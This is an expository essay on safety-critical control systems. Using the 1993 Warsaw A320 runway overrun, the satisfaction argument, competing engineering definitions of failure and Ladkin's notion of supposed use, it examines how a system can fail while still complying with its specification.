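# Unstated requirements and the recognition of failure in safety-critical control

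## Requirements, specifications and the world a controller acts on

A safety-critical control system is a computer, together with its sensors and actuators, whose misbehaviour can kill or injure people. Examples include flight controls, railway signals and reactor protection systems. Engineers build such a system from a written specification, which states what the system shall do, and check the finished product against it. A product that passes can still kill people if the specification's writers left out something that mattered or held a false belief about the world. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. One of its standard examples is an airliner that ran off the end of a wet runway in Poland.

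### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 64 passengers and six crew, approached Warsaw as a weather front crossed the airport. The control tower warned of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind over a short distance, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual instructed. They banked to the right to counter a crosswind. By then the wind had shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the permitted maximum of 10.

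An A320 on the ground slows down by means of spoilers (panels that destroy the lift of the wings), thrust reversers (which turn the engine exhaust forwards) and wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in flight could bring the aircraft down, so the braking logic kept them shut until sensors indicated a landing. The conditions were these:

- Ground spoilers extended if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels of both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots.
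- Thrust reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed. Wheel speed played no part.
- Wheel brakes, in their primary mode, worked once the wheels of both gears exceeded 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

The pilots had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers.

The right gear touched down at 15:33:48, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the bank kept the load off the left gear. The pilots believed both gears were on the runway. They tried the brakes and, four seconds after the first contact, selected full reverse thrust, but neither had any effect. The left shock absorber compressed at 15:33:57, at the 1,525 m mark. The delay, about nine seconds according to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, occurred because the touchdown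 was very light and the left leg had not compressed far enough for the aircraft's logic to register a landing.

After that, all the braking systems worked. The spoilers were fully out within two seconds, the wheel brakes took hold after about four, and the reversers reached full power within five. But 1,275 m of flooded runway was too little to stop in. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m further on. The training captain in the right-hand seat died, and so did a passenger whom the smoke probably overcame before he could leave his seat.

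Investigators found no defect in the aircraft that would explain the delay. The recorded times fit the stated conditions, since the locks released when the second shock absorber compressed. In that sense the software did what its designers had specified. This judgement relies on published descriptions of the logic, not on the software's internal specification, which is a different and more detailed document. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) treats the flight crew operating manual as a high-level specification and quotes its braking rules in full. The manual, too, requires a signal of main gear compression for reverse thrust.

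### What the terms mean

Writers on requirements use "system" in two senses. *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2003) uses it to mean the software together with its surroundings, as does the software engineer Michael Jackson in his later work. The narrower sense is more convenient here, so the *system* is what engineers build, in this case the braking controller with its sensors and actuators. The *environment* is the part of the world that is relevant to its job, which at Warsaw included the landing gear, the runway, the water on it, the wind and the pilots.

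A system's *service* is what it delivers to the people who depend on it. The pilots depended on the controller for the ability to slow down after landing. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, though theorists disagree about what makes a service correct.

A *requirement* is a condition that people need the system to bring about or keep true in the world, whether or not anyone has written it down. For example, it is a requirement that a landing aircraft stop before the runway ends. The profession uses the word more loosely. The IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, defines it as both a condition that a user needs and the documented representation of one (reproduced in *Requirements Iceberg*, Berry, 2004). Using both meanings at once makes it hard to say that a requirement is missing from the document. This report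 therefore calls the document the *written specification*. It states what the system shall do, and people build and check the system against it.

A specification relies on *domain assumptions*, which are claims about how the environment behaves. They differ from requirements in grammatical mood. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from a 1997 paper by Jackson and Pamela Zave, calls a requirement "optative", because it expresses a wish, and a domain assumption "indicative", because it describes what is true with or without the machine. Engineers can negotiate changes to a requirement, but they cannot correct a false domain assumption that way.

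A *hazard* is a state that can lead to an accident if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The braking logic had to deal with two hazards: reversers open in flight, and an aircraft moving fast along the ground with its reversers shut. A stricter test for "landed" makes the reversers less likely to open in flight but more likely to stay shut on the runway.

### The satisfaction argument

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) explains how a document about sensor signals and valves can ensure something about aircraft and embankments. Requirements engineers now generally use this explanation, which the paper develops through the example of a zoo turnstile.

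The zoo needs the number of entries never to exceed the number of coins paid. The controlling computer can sense a coin or a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier, but it cannot detect an entry or make anyone pay. A programmer therefore cannot implement the requirement as it stands. Jackson and Zave allowed a specification to mention only events that the computer shares with the environment, constrain only events that the computer controls, and depend only on what has already happened.

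Facts about the turnstile close the gap. A visitor must push before entering, so entries never exceed pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier. If the computer keeps pushes from exceeding coins, then at all times

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

and the zoo has what it wanted. One difficulty remains, which is time. When a push uses up the last coin in credit, the computer must lock the barrier before the next push. Hydraulic damping in the mechanism guarantees at least 760 milliseconds between one push and the next, so the specification tells the computer to lock in less than that. The figure looks like a software parameter, but it comes from the damping. Should the damper wear until visitors can push again after 500 milliseconds, a computer that locks after 700 would still obey its specification and would let people in free.

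In general form, with D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the argument is

D, S ⊢ R

If the environment behaves as D describes and the system behaves as S demands, the requirement logically follows. Van Lamsweerde calls this a satisfaction argument in *From Worlds to Machines*. He splits D into properties that hold by natural law and assumptions that might stop holding, and he requires all the premises to be consistent with one another. Consistency matters because contradictory premises entail any conclusion, so the argument could prove that a landing will be safe even when it won't be.

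### The argument applied to the landing

The usual textbook version of the Warsaw accident concerns the wheels. M stands for "the aircraft is moving on the runway", W for "the wheels are turning" and T for "reverse thrust is available", and ↔ means "if and only if".

| Line | In words | In symbols | On a flooded runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain assumption | The wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | W ↔ M | False |
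| Specification | Reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheels are turning | T ↔ W | True |
| Requirement | Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway | T ↔ M | False |

The requirement follows logically from the specification, because the domain assumption permits replacing W with M. But tyres can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without gripping, and then the aircraft moves while the wheels do not turn. Van Lamsweerde names the domain assumption as the one that may have failed, but only half of it did. The false half was "If the aircraft is on the runway, the wheels are turning", which the pilots needed to be true in order to stop. The other half, "If the wheels are turning, the aircraft is on the runway", is what keeps the reversers shut in flight, and it remained true.

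The real logic differed from the textbook version. The specification for the reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone. With C for "both shock absorbers are compressed", it was T ↔ C, and it assumed C ↔ M. From 15:33:48 to 15:33:57 the aircraft covered some 755 m of runway with C false. This was because its speed left the wings carrying weight that should have been on the gear, and because it was banked to one side, as is ordinary when landing in a crosswind. Water on the tyres played no part in keeping C false. The wheels mattered for the spoilers, which had the 72-knot condition as an alternative. The spoilers stayed retracted, so that condition must have been false as well.

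A defender of the designers could reply, with some force, that C ↔ M was never false, because an aircraft with one leg down has not yet landed. Jackson and Zave insist that every term in such an argument needs a designation, an informal description by which people can recognise the thing in the world, and "on the runway" could be designated in several ways. In the operating manual passage that Ladkin quotes, the spoilers extend at main gear "touch down", with no load given. If touchdown means 6,300 kg on each leg, the assumption is true by definition, but the requirement no longer expresses what the people on board needed, which was to stop before the embankment.

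That need is one level higher, and van Lamsweerde shows how to reach it by chaining satisfaction arguments together. "The aircraft stops on the runway" follows from "braking is available after touchdown" only with further assumptions about touchdown speed, touchdown point and runway grip. Those assumptions were also doubtful. The pilots landed fast and long, with a tailwind beyond the limit. Lufthansa's manual allowed them the extra 20 knots if the runway was long enough, but its tables gave no way to calculate how much more runway they would need at that speed.

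Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, observed that much Internet discussion of aircraft accidents was qualitative, and that without numbers nobody could judge whether the effects under discussion were important, especially where software was concerned. The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the nine-second delay mattered at Warsaw. Between the left gear's contact and the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed from 154 knots to 72 in 1,275 m, an average of about 1.9 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from the first contact, at 170 knots, it would have needed about 2,000 m of the 2,030 m available. This estimate ignores changes in grip and the time that the devices take to deploy, so it cannot show that the aircraft would have stopped, but it suggests that the lock took away nearly all the margin that the pilots' fast approach had left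 them. The official finding attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and listed the braking logic among the factors that affected their actions. Warsaw is therefore a clear example of a false domain assumption, though that assumption was not the accident's only cause.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its written specification, from *validation*, which checks whether meeting that specification would give people what they need. Based on the published conditions, the A320's braking system would have passed verification while the pilots were pulling the reverse levers without effect.

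In terms of the formula, verification checks whether the finished system does S, and validation covers everything else. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, accordingly teach the satisfaction argument as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". The name slightly overstates what the formula can do. Logic can settle whether D and S entail R, and a computer can check the proof, but whether D is true depends on how tyres, water and pilots actually behave, and whether R is what people need is for those people to say. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research literature, concludes that validation depends heavily on knowledge of the field in which the system will work.

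Van Lamsweerde illustrates the point with a car whose controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up because the driver wants to start. Switching on the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the controller may release the brake when the driver wants to stay still. Comparing the program with its specification will not reveal a mistake.

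The target failure rate for the A320's electrical flight controls was one in a billion per flight hour, and Ladkin notes that no reasonable amount of testing alone can demonstrate such a rate. But even perfect verification would not have changed what happened at Warsaw. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson judges that most failures in software development have causes other than a program departing from its formal specification. He gives no count to support this, but Warsaw fits it.

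Twenty years after the turnstile paper, Jackson (2015) returned to the zoo example in *Requirements, Behaviours and Software Engineering* and listed some of the assumptions that keep the problem small, such as the absence of fires, earthquakes and sumo wrestlers. Such a list has no obvious end, which raises the first of three questions about specification and failure: can anyone write down every requirement and domain assumption that matters? Second, the false premise in the argument is easy to find once an aircraft has slid off a wet runway, but how much could the designers have seen beforehand? Third, if some requirements and assumptions remain unwritten, how can anyone recognise that a system has failed when its behaviour agrees with everything in the specification?

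## What counts as a failure: four definitions compared

The braking logic at Warsaw followed its published conditions, but the pilots could not slow the aircraft down. Whether the braking system failed during those nine seconds depends on the definition of "failed", and engineers disagree about it. In *Failure*, his doctoral thesis in the philosophy of technology, Del Frate (2014) surveyed thirty engineering definitions with two colleagues and added others he had found since. Four kinds of definition matter here because they judge a system by different standards: its function, a document, a customer's expectations or the condition of the material.

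### The definitions

The most widely quoted definition comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology. In 1990 it defined failure as "the termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function". Del Frate (2012), in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, reports that many textbooks quote this wording and that some engineers call it the traditional definition. The IEC treats a failure as an event that leaves the item in a *fault*, the state of being unable to perform a required function. Inability during planned maintenance or for lack of external resources does not count as a fault.

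In practice, "termination" in this definition means that performance has passed a set limit, even if the item still works to some degree. A shutdown valve in a chemical plant, for example, stops a flow of fluid in an emergency. Its designers might set a target closing time of 10 seconds and accept anything from 6 to 14, because a valve that closes too fast causes pressure shocks and one that closes too slowly is useless. If wear makes the valve close faster and faster, it fails once its closing time drops below 6 seconds, although it still closes. At 6.1 seconds it is still functioning, even though it is close to the limit.

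The definition also concerns the ability to perform, whether or not the item is in use, so a printer can fail on a shop shelf without anybody noticing. An item that never had the ability, perhaps because of a design flaw, is in a fault state but has not failed.

The weak point is the term "required function". The IEC vocabulary explains it as a function necessary to provide a service, and a service as a set of functions, but leaves "function" undefined. Del Frate points out that this is circular. Reliability engineers usually avoid the circularity by naming functions with a verb and a noun, such as "pump fluid".

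The IEEE's glossary of software terms, also from 1990, defined "failure" and "fault" differently from the IEC. It defined a failure as an inability to perform required functions "within specified performance requirements", which is close to what the IEC called a fault. It defined a fault as a defect, such as a broken wire or an incorrect step in a program. A 2006 IEC standard on reliability analysis repeated the IEC's 1990 definitions but added a note that it would use the terms interchangeably "for historical reasons".

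Other definitions rely on the written specification. Under a 1981 United States military standard, an item has failed if it "does not, or would not, perform as previously specified". In 1992 the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie and his co-authors proposed a similar definition for computing, in which failure is "deviation of the delivered service from compliance with the specification". Del Frate adds the condition that the item must have been used in the environment it was designed for. This excludes cases like that of a mountaineer who complained that his iPod fell silent on the way up Everest. The player had stopped working, but it had not departed from Apple's specification, which gave a maximum altitude of 3,000 metres.

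Chillarege (1996), in *What Is Software Failure?*, rejected Laprie's rule for software because, he argued, most software products have no well-defined specification and their customers do not expect one. He proposed that a product has failed when "the customer's expectation has not been met" or the customer cannot do useful work with it. He also said that about 90% of the problems customers report require no change to the program, because they concern matters such as installation, configuration and use. A definition limited to programming defects excludes these problems. Chillarege (2024), in *Software Reliability*, repeats the argument with a similar figure and grades failures by the kind and severity of the "pain" they cause. He cites no published data for the percentage in either article.

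The material definition is closest to everyday speech, in which a thing has failed when it has broken. Del Frate defines a material failure more exactly as a permanent change in an item's shape, or in the physical or chemical properties of its material, that leaves the item unable to perform as specified or substantially more likely to become so. "Permanent" means lasting until someone repairs it, so a valve that seizes in the heat and frees itself on cooling has not failed in this sense. An item can also fail in its function by not breaking, as when a shear pin designed to snap under overload stays whole.

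### Four hard cases

An electric wheelchair went out of control at a subway station, drove off the platform and badly injured its driver. Investigators found that an electromagnetic field at 1.89 GHz, a frequency that digital telephone networks use, had set it moving. The specification required insulation against fields only up to 1 GHz, and the manufacturer denied responsibility because the chair complied. The court disagreed and held that the specification of a wheelchair for public spaces should have allowed for telephone networks.

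The wheelchair did not depart from its specification and its material was undamaged, but it disappointed its user. Whether it failed under the functional definition depends on how its function is worded. On the platform, the chair lost the ability to "carry the user where the user steers", but not the ability to "carry the user where no field exceeds 1 GHz". The IEC vocabulary cannot settle which wording to use, because it does not define a function. The Warsaw accident, in which two people died, gets the same four verdicts for the same reasons.

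Del Frate imagines a trailer barrel for hauling chemicals that left the factory with a crack near the top. The barrel violates its specification, which gives a larger capacity, but the user is content because they never fill it high enough to leak. Del Frate judges that the barrel has not failed in its function either. That is doubtful, since the IEC's definition concerns ability, and this barrel cannot hold its rated volume whether or not anyone tries to fill it.

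This example is based on a real barrel. Someone had washed it with contaminated water and not dried it, and bacteria had severely corroded the steel inside, though it did not leak. The engineer who investigated it called this a failure, but other engineers discussing the case replied that the barrel was "still functioning properly". By Del Frate's account, both were right, because the material had failed but the barrel still performed its function. The barrel had not failed by its specification either, because it had been exposed to conditions its makers had not designed it for.

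The remaining case is a product that its maker recalls before anyone has used it. A recall by Ford comes close. In the early 1980s the company introduced an electronic ignition module, aiming for customers to return no more than 1.6% of them. The modules had to withstand 125 °C, which Ford took to be the highest temperature under the bonnet. Engine compartments were hotter than that, returns far exceeded the target, and Ford recalled the modules after a few months of use. Suppose instead that Ford had measured the temperature sooner and recalled the modules while the cars were still at the dealers.

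No module would then have lost an ability. In the IEC's terms, modules that could never have survived a hot engine compartment would have had a fault from the start but would not have failed. A module that withstood 125 °C would have met its temperature requirement, but the product as a whole would have been on course to exceed its target for returns, and the military standard's "would not" can be read broadly enough to cover that. No drivers would have been disappointed, and no material would have been damaged.

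| Case | Required function | Specification | Customer's expectation | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair that complied and injured its driver | Failed, if the function includes use near telephones | Not failed | Failed | Not failed |
| Barrel with an unnoticed crack | Not failed for Del Frate; at fault if the function is to hold the rated volume | Failed | Not failed | Not failed |
| Corroded barrel that still holds fluid | Not failed | Not failed | Not failed, at least until the owner finds out | Failed |
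| Ignition modules recalled before use | At fault, but not failed | Single module not failed; product arguably failed | Not failed | Not failed |

The specification is the easiest of the four standards to apply, since it only requires comparing behaviour with a document. In the wheelchair case, the one where somebody was hurt, this standard gives the answer the court would not accept.

### Are the definitions independent?

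Del Frate argues that the functional, specification-based and material definitions cannot be reduced to one. An event may or may not count as a failure under each definition, which gives eight possible combinations, and he describes a version of the trailer barrel for each. In some versions, for instance, there is a functional failure but no departure from specification.

| What happened to the barrel | Function | Specification | Material |
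|---|---|---|---|
| Bad washing corroded it, but it holds fluid | No | No | Yes |
| Bad washing corroded it until it leaked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Poor steel corroded under proper use, but it holds fluid | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poor steel corroded under proper use until it leaked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It leaks through a bad weld | Yes | Yes | No |
| It has a crack above the level to which anyone fills it | No | Yes | No |
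| The user overfilled it and the fluid expanded and leaked | Yes | No | No |
| It works as intended | No | No | No |

"Yes" means that the barrel has failed by that definition. Since all eight combinations are possible, any two verdicts leave the third undetermined. The proof depends on every row, but the doubt already raised applies to the row with the unnoticed crack. A pump that delivers its full flow but runs louder than specified would be a better example for that row.

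The table shows that the verdicts are independent, but the ideas behind them are less so. Del Frate's own material definition mentions the ability "to perform as specified". All metal ages, so an engineer can decide which changes to an item's steel amount to failure only by knowing what the item should do.

He leaves the expectation view out of the table, but it does not follow from the other three either. Chillarege describes a warehouse application whose confusing prompts led users to enter wrong orders. The code was correct and nothing had broken, but customers were still unhappy. With better-trained users, the same application might have satisfied everyone. Den Ouden, Lu and colleagues (2005), in *A customer-focused reliability approach*, call a mismatch between product and specification a "hard" failure and a mismatch between specification and customer requirements a "soft" one. The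 wheelchair was a soft failure in this sense, though the term understates what happened on the platform.

### The designers' goals as the standard

Del Frate's 2012 paper asks why the traditional definition misses events that engineers readily call failures. It finds four assumptions in the definition:

- *Missing functionality*: an item fails only when it can no longer perform a required function within acceptable limits.
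- *Utilization context*: failures happen in use, or in tests that stand in for use.
- *Item level*: what fails is an individual physical object.
- *Negativity*: failures are unwanted, even when they do no harm.

He argues that engineering practice violates all but the last of these assumptions. A swing bridge had worked as expected for six months when a routine inspection found wear on the shafts of all three castors that carried it. The investigators described the castors as failed and had the bearing material replaced, though the bridge had never stopped moving. In another case, wrong heat settings cracked a batch of car bearings during manufacture, and the engineers wrote of "premature failure" although nobody had yet used the parts. Ford's modules violate the assumption about individual objects. Many of them worked well in cold regions, and the product counted as a failure because of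 its rate of returns, which is not a property of any single module.

These examples show how engineers talk, but a defender of the IEC definition could answer that engineers sometimes talk loosely and that the castors were only about to fail. Del Frate accepts the usage because he aims to capture it. He attributes the narrowness of the traditional definition to an older way of organising design, in which a company fixed the end user's needs at the start and each department then worked within them. Many companies now use teams that also represent manufacturing, maintenance and disposal, and a product can fail to meet the needs of any of these.

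He therefore counts an object, process or service as a *product failure* if it is unable to meet "the design team's goals for which it has been developed". This definition covers the castors, the bearings and the ignition modules. It also covers the wheelchair, because the designers' main goal was a chair that people could use safely in public, and the specification expressed that goal badly.

The result depends on stating the goal generally enough. Had the team's goal been "a chair that resists fields up to 1 GHz", the chair would have achieved it. The definition also covers only the interests the team took on. Del Frate accepts this for large sport utility vehicles, whose weight and stiffness make severe injury more likely in collisions with other vehicles. A Ford director conceded in 1997 that "crash compatibility was not an active part of design". Since crash compatibility was not a goal,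 Del Frate concludes that a vehicle such as the Ford Explorer was not a product failure, though there might be compelling reasons to call it dangerous. This is a serious gap for a safety engineer, because the people in the other car need to survive whether or not the design team made that a goal.

### Yellman's objection to the expectation view

Ted Yellman, an engineer at Boeing, agreed with Chillarege in *Failures and related topics* (1999) that customers' expectations should come first. But according to Del Frate, Yellman observed that engineers will call a product a failure if it demonstrably performs below its specification, even if customers think it has met their expectations.

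Yellman's objection is persuasive where users cannot see what they are getting. Passengers cannot tell when one of an aircraft's redundant computers has stopped, so their satisfaction is not evidence that it is running. Chillarege could reply with his 2024 example of a bank whose records give the wrong value for a transaction although the account balance is right. Only a customer who checks will notice, but Chillarege counts it as a failure. His definition allows this if an expectation can go unmet without anyone feeling disappointed, since all the customers expected correct records, including those who never looked. On that reading, his definition holds up in most of Yellman's cases.

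It does not hold for a customer who really expects less than the specification promises, like the user of the cracked barrel. The barrel's maker has good reason to record a failure, because the next buyer may fill the barrel to the top. But if a specification is stricter than anyone needs, a product that narrowly misses it harms and disappoints nobody, and only the document supports calling that a failure. Yellman's point shows that customers are not the only people entitled to say that something has failed, but not that the specification is always right.

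The expectation view has further problems in safety-critical work. The people at risk are often not customers, and customers can expect too much, as the mountaineer did. Chillarege also accepts that his standard is "a moving target", which changes as technology and customers' knowledge develop. That may suit a software company deciding what to improve, but it suits an aviation authority less well, because a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours means little if the rule for counting failures keeps changing.

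### Faults, errors and failures

After their 1992 definition, specialists in dependable computing, Laprie's field, came to see that compliance with the specification was not enough, because the specification itself could be inadequate. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which became a standard reference, defines a system's *function* as what the system is intended to do, and the functional specification describes that function. The *service* is the system's behaviour as perceived by its users, who may be people or other systems. Service is correct when it implements the function, and a failure is a departure from correct service.

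They explain how failures come about by means of a chain. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, until some input or condition activates it and it produces an error. The error may then spread, as one part of a computation passes wrong values to the next. If it reaches the boundary where the system delivers its service, and makes that service incorrect, the system has failed. A component's failure is in turn a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the chain can start again one level up:

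fault → error → failure → fault → …

The wheelchair's lack of insulation above 1 GHz was a dormant internal fault. The telephone field was an external fault, which could do harm only because of the internal one. Together they presumably put the drive electronics into a state that commanded movement the driver had not requested. That state was the error. The failure occurred when the chair moved. If a second circuit had checked each command against the position of the driver's joystick, the error could have occurred without causing a failure. Many errors never cause one, because redundancy catches them or because the system overwrites the wrong value before using it.

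The dependability chain gives "fault" a third meaning. The IEC uses the word for the state of being unable to perform as required, which normally follows a failure, and the IEEE uses it for a defect. In the dependability chain, a fault precedes the failure and causes it, and it can be an event outside the system as well as a defect within it. A reader who sees "the fault occurred first" in an accident report needs to know which definition the writer was using.

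Because a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, somebody has to decide where the causes stop. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier version of the scheme, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell say that the idea of a fault "serves to stop recursion". Without it, an investigator could go on to ask why programmers make mistakes. They add that the answer depends on viewpoint, so a developer and a repair shop may name different faults for the same error. The wheelchair's manufacturer might have blamed the telephone network, but the court went further back, to the 1 GHz figure in the specification.

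### Failure while complying with the specification

The 2004 paper's definition allows for the court's answer. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service fails when it departs from its functional specification, but it can also fail while complying, "because this specification did not adequately describe the system function". They call such a defect in the specification a specification fault, a category that includes omissions and unwarranted assumptions and so covers a false domain assumption like the one at Warsaw.

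This clause would make no sense if the specification were the standard of correctness. A service that complied would then be correct by definition, and no inadequacy in the specification could make it a failure. The clause can be true only if the specification describes something that can differ from what the specification says about it. The paper confirms this reading by defining failure in relation to the function, and explicitly not to the description of the function.

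The clause is less clear about what this further standard is. Avižienis and colleagues define the function as what the system is "intended to do", but they do not say whose intention counts. If it is the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer intended resistance only up to 1 GHz, then the specification described the function adequately and the wheelchair did not fail. They seem to want the opposite result, since they explain the clause by saying that a service may comply with the specification and still be unacceptable to its users. That makes their "function" close to a requirement, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

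They also accept that, as a result, people may recognise such a failure only from its consequences and may disagree about whether it was one. In the paper's words, failures "can be subjective and disputable", and identifying them may take judgement.

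## What it would mean for a specification to be complete

If a service can fail while complying with its specification, as Avižienis and colleagues allow, something else must define correct service. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, proposed that the standard is everything users expect of the system, including expectations they have never stated. He called this the system's *supposed use* in a paper on correctness in system engineering, written in 1995 and revised in 1997. A written specification is then complete if it permits nothing that the supposed use rules out.

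### A refrigerator that meets its specification

Ladkin's first example is his own refrigerator, which does not keep food cold. He considers two specifications for it. The first requires the refrigerator to keep things cold, and it fails. The second permits any behaviour at all, so the refrigerator meets it whatever it does. This second specification can be written ¬(P ∧ ¬P), "it is not the case that P is both true and false", which is always true.

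"The refrigerator is correct" must be short for a statement that also involves a specification. If correctness were a property of the appliance alone, like its weight, the refrigerator would be both correct, because of the proof, and incorrect, because the food is warm, which is a contradiction.

Ladkin designed the example to answer the philosopher James Fetzer, who had argued in 1988 that nobody can prove with certainty how a physical machine running a program will behave. A refrigerator with a microprocessor in it is a physical machine, and the proof covers everything it will ever do. A defender of Fetzer could reply that this is possible only because the proof predicts nothing about what the refrigerator will do. Ladkin claims that the example changes the question from whether such proofs are possible to which pairs of system and specification allow them, and he doesn't claim that it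 is useful. This is a fair objection to Fetzer's claim that no such proof is possible, but it gives no reason to expect a similar proof for an aircraft's brakes.

### Supposed use and match

In Ladkin's account, the supposed use of an airliner includes flying without crashing and always taking off and landing successfully. He finds such expectations by imagining a crash in which the pilots did everything they should have done. People would say that the aircraft shouldn't have crashed, and in saying so they would state part of its supposed use. He accepts that people discover some parts only after a real accident. Supposed use is close to the sum of the requirements, but the two can differ because people sometimes need things they haven't thought to expect.

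To compare a specification with a supposed use, Ladkin treats each as picking out a set of behaviours. A behaviour is a course of events, and it can include what the environment does as well as what the system does. The specification *matches* the supposed use only if

behaviours the specification permits ⊆ behaviours the supposed use permits

where ⊆ means "are all among". A single permitted behaviour that users would reject is enough to break the match.

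A simplified version of the A320's reverser lock illustrates the test. Here, a behaviour is a single moment of a landing, described by three facts: whether the aircraft is in the air or on the runway (it counts as on the runway once one leg is down), whether the signal that both shock absorbers are compressed is on, and whether the reversers are available. This gives eight possible behaviours. Under the specification, the reversers are available if and only if the signal is on. The pilots expect them to be available if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

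| Behaviour | Aircraft | Signal | Reversers | Specification permits it | Pilots accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On runway | On | Available | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | On runway | On | Locked | No | No |
| 3 | On runway | Off | Available | No | Yes |
| 4 | On runway | Off | Locked | Yes | No |
| 5 | In the air | On | Available | Yes | No |
| 6 | In the air | On | Locked | No | Yes |
| 7 | In the air | Off | Available | No | No |
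| 8 | In the air | Off | Locked | Yes | Yes |

The pilots would reject two of the four behaviours that the specification permits. Behaviour 4 occurred at Warsaw, and behaviour 5 could occur if a faulty sensor indicated compression in flight. The specification therefore does not match the supposed use.

The designers' domain assumption, that the signal is on exactly when the aircraft is on the runway, rules out behaviours 3, 4, 5 and 6. Of the other four, the specification permits only 1 and 8, and the pilots accept both. The satisfaction argument D, S ⊢ R therefore shows that what the specification permits matches what the pilots accept when D holds. The specification still permits behaviours 4 and 5, and an engineer who relies on the argument is predicting that they will not occur.

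If the designers had copied the pilots' expectation into the specification, the two would have matched perfectly, but no controller that senses only the compression signal could have met the specification. When the signal is off, such a controller cannot tell an aircraft on the runway from one in the air. It must either lock the reversers in both cases, which allows behaviour 4, or release them in both, which allows behaviour 7. A specification that matches the pilots' expectation and can also be implemented needs either another sensor or a domain assumption that is true.

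The test works in one direction only. The specification bans behaviours 3 and 6, which the pilots would accept, but this does not count against the match. Ladkin was uneasy about the asymmetry because a specification and a supposed use are meant to say the same thing, which suggests that the relation should be symmetric. If it were, two descriptions in the same language could match only if they were logically equivalent. The one-way test suits safety better, because a specification that is stricter than anyone needs may cost money but permits nothing that users would reject.

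Another of Ladkin's examples involves no software. A new worker in a bicycle factory receives instructions on how the parts join: spokes fit into hubs, tyres fit on rims, and wheels fit on the frame in two places. He follows the instructions and produces a bicycle with one wheel. The instructions included where each part goes but not the requirement that every place have its part. Ladkin adds that they also omitted a more basic requirement, that the bicycle be rideable.

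*Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter on software assurance, points out that if "requirements" means the specification, engineers have no word for a case in which a system fulfils its specification but leaves the need unmet. It finds this gap in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, which defines software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. This definition leaves out what people need, so software that resembled the one-wheeled bicycle could pass both verification and validation.

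### Blaming the software by elimination

On 19 January 1995 an X-31A research aircraft crashed in California after ice formed in the airspeed probe that fed its computerised flight controls. Andy Fuller, an engineer, first blamed a software bug. He conceded in the RISKS Digest (1995), an online forum on the dangers of computers, that he had been hasty, because the software was probably never designed to detect ice and had acted as its programmers intended. Ladkin's essay on the crash reports that Mary Shafer, a NASA engineer, blamed neither a software bug nor pilot error. The project had decided not to heat the probe, and she considered the crash an operational mishap.

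People often reach the software by elimination. Ladkin's paper analyses an argument that a colleague had offered as typical of industry, without endorsing it:

- The system failed.
- Its hardware did not fail.
- The system is composed of hardware and software.
- Therefore the software failed.

As it stands, the argument is invalid. It becomes valid if we add the premise that whenever a system fails, at least one of its parts has failed. But the landing at Warsaw counts against this premise if hardware and software are the only parts.

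Ladkin keeps the premise and lengthens the list of parts. He counts the specification as a part of the system, so the premise becomes:

system failed → hardware failed, or software failed, or specification failed

If the hardware worked, it now follows only that either the software or the specification failed. A specification fails when it does not match the intended use. Ladkin thought such failures too common to leave out, citing Robyn Lutz's 1993 research on failures in critical computer systems. By his summary, over 95% of those failures arose in circumstances that the specification had not covered, rather than from faulty hardware or software that did not meet its specification.

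It is odd to call a document part of a machine. It is more natural to treat correctness as a relation between a system and a specification outside it, and this view explains the refrigerator equally well. Ladkin rejects it because it makes the argument from elimination hard to repair. "The hardware did not fail" would have to mean that the hardware met some specification, which could not be the specification of the whole system. A bicycle's specification, for example, calls for a front wheel and a rear wheel, so a front wheel cannot meet it alone, even if nothing is wrong with the wheel. Each part would need its own specification, along with a rule for combining them, and Ladkin thought that nobody yet understood such rules well enough.

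His solution avoids stating the rule but still needs it. Anyone who says the hardware did not fail is judging it by some standard, which the argument leaves unspecified.

Even when everyone agrees that something was wrong, it may be unclear which part to blame. In the discussion that Ladkin summarises, Peter Mellor, a software safety specialist at City University, pointed out that engineers can often put the same function in hardware or in software. They could have changed the A320's braking behaviour by rewriting the program or by making the landing-gear switches close under a smaller load. The fact that a software change would fix a problem is therefore not evidence that the software caused it.

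### A failure of design alone

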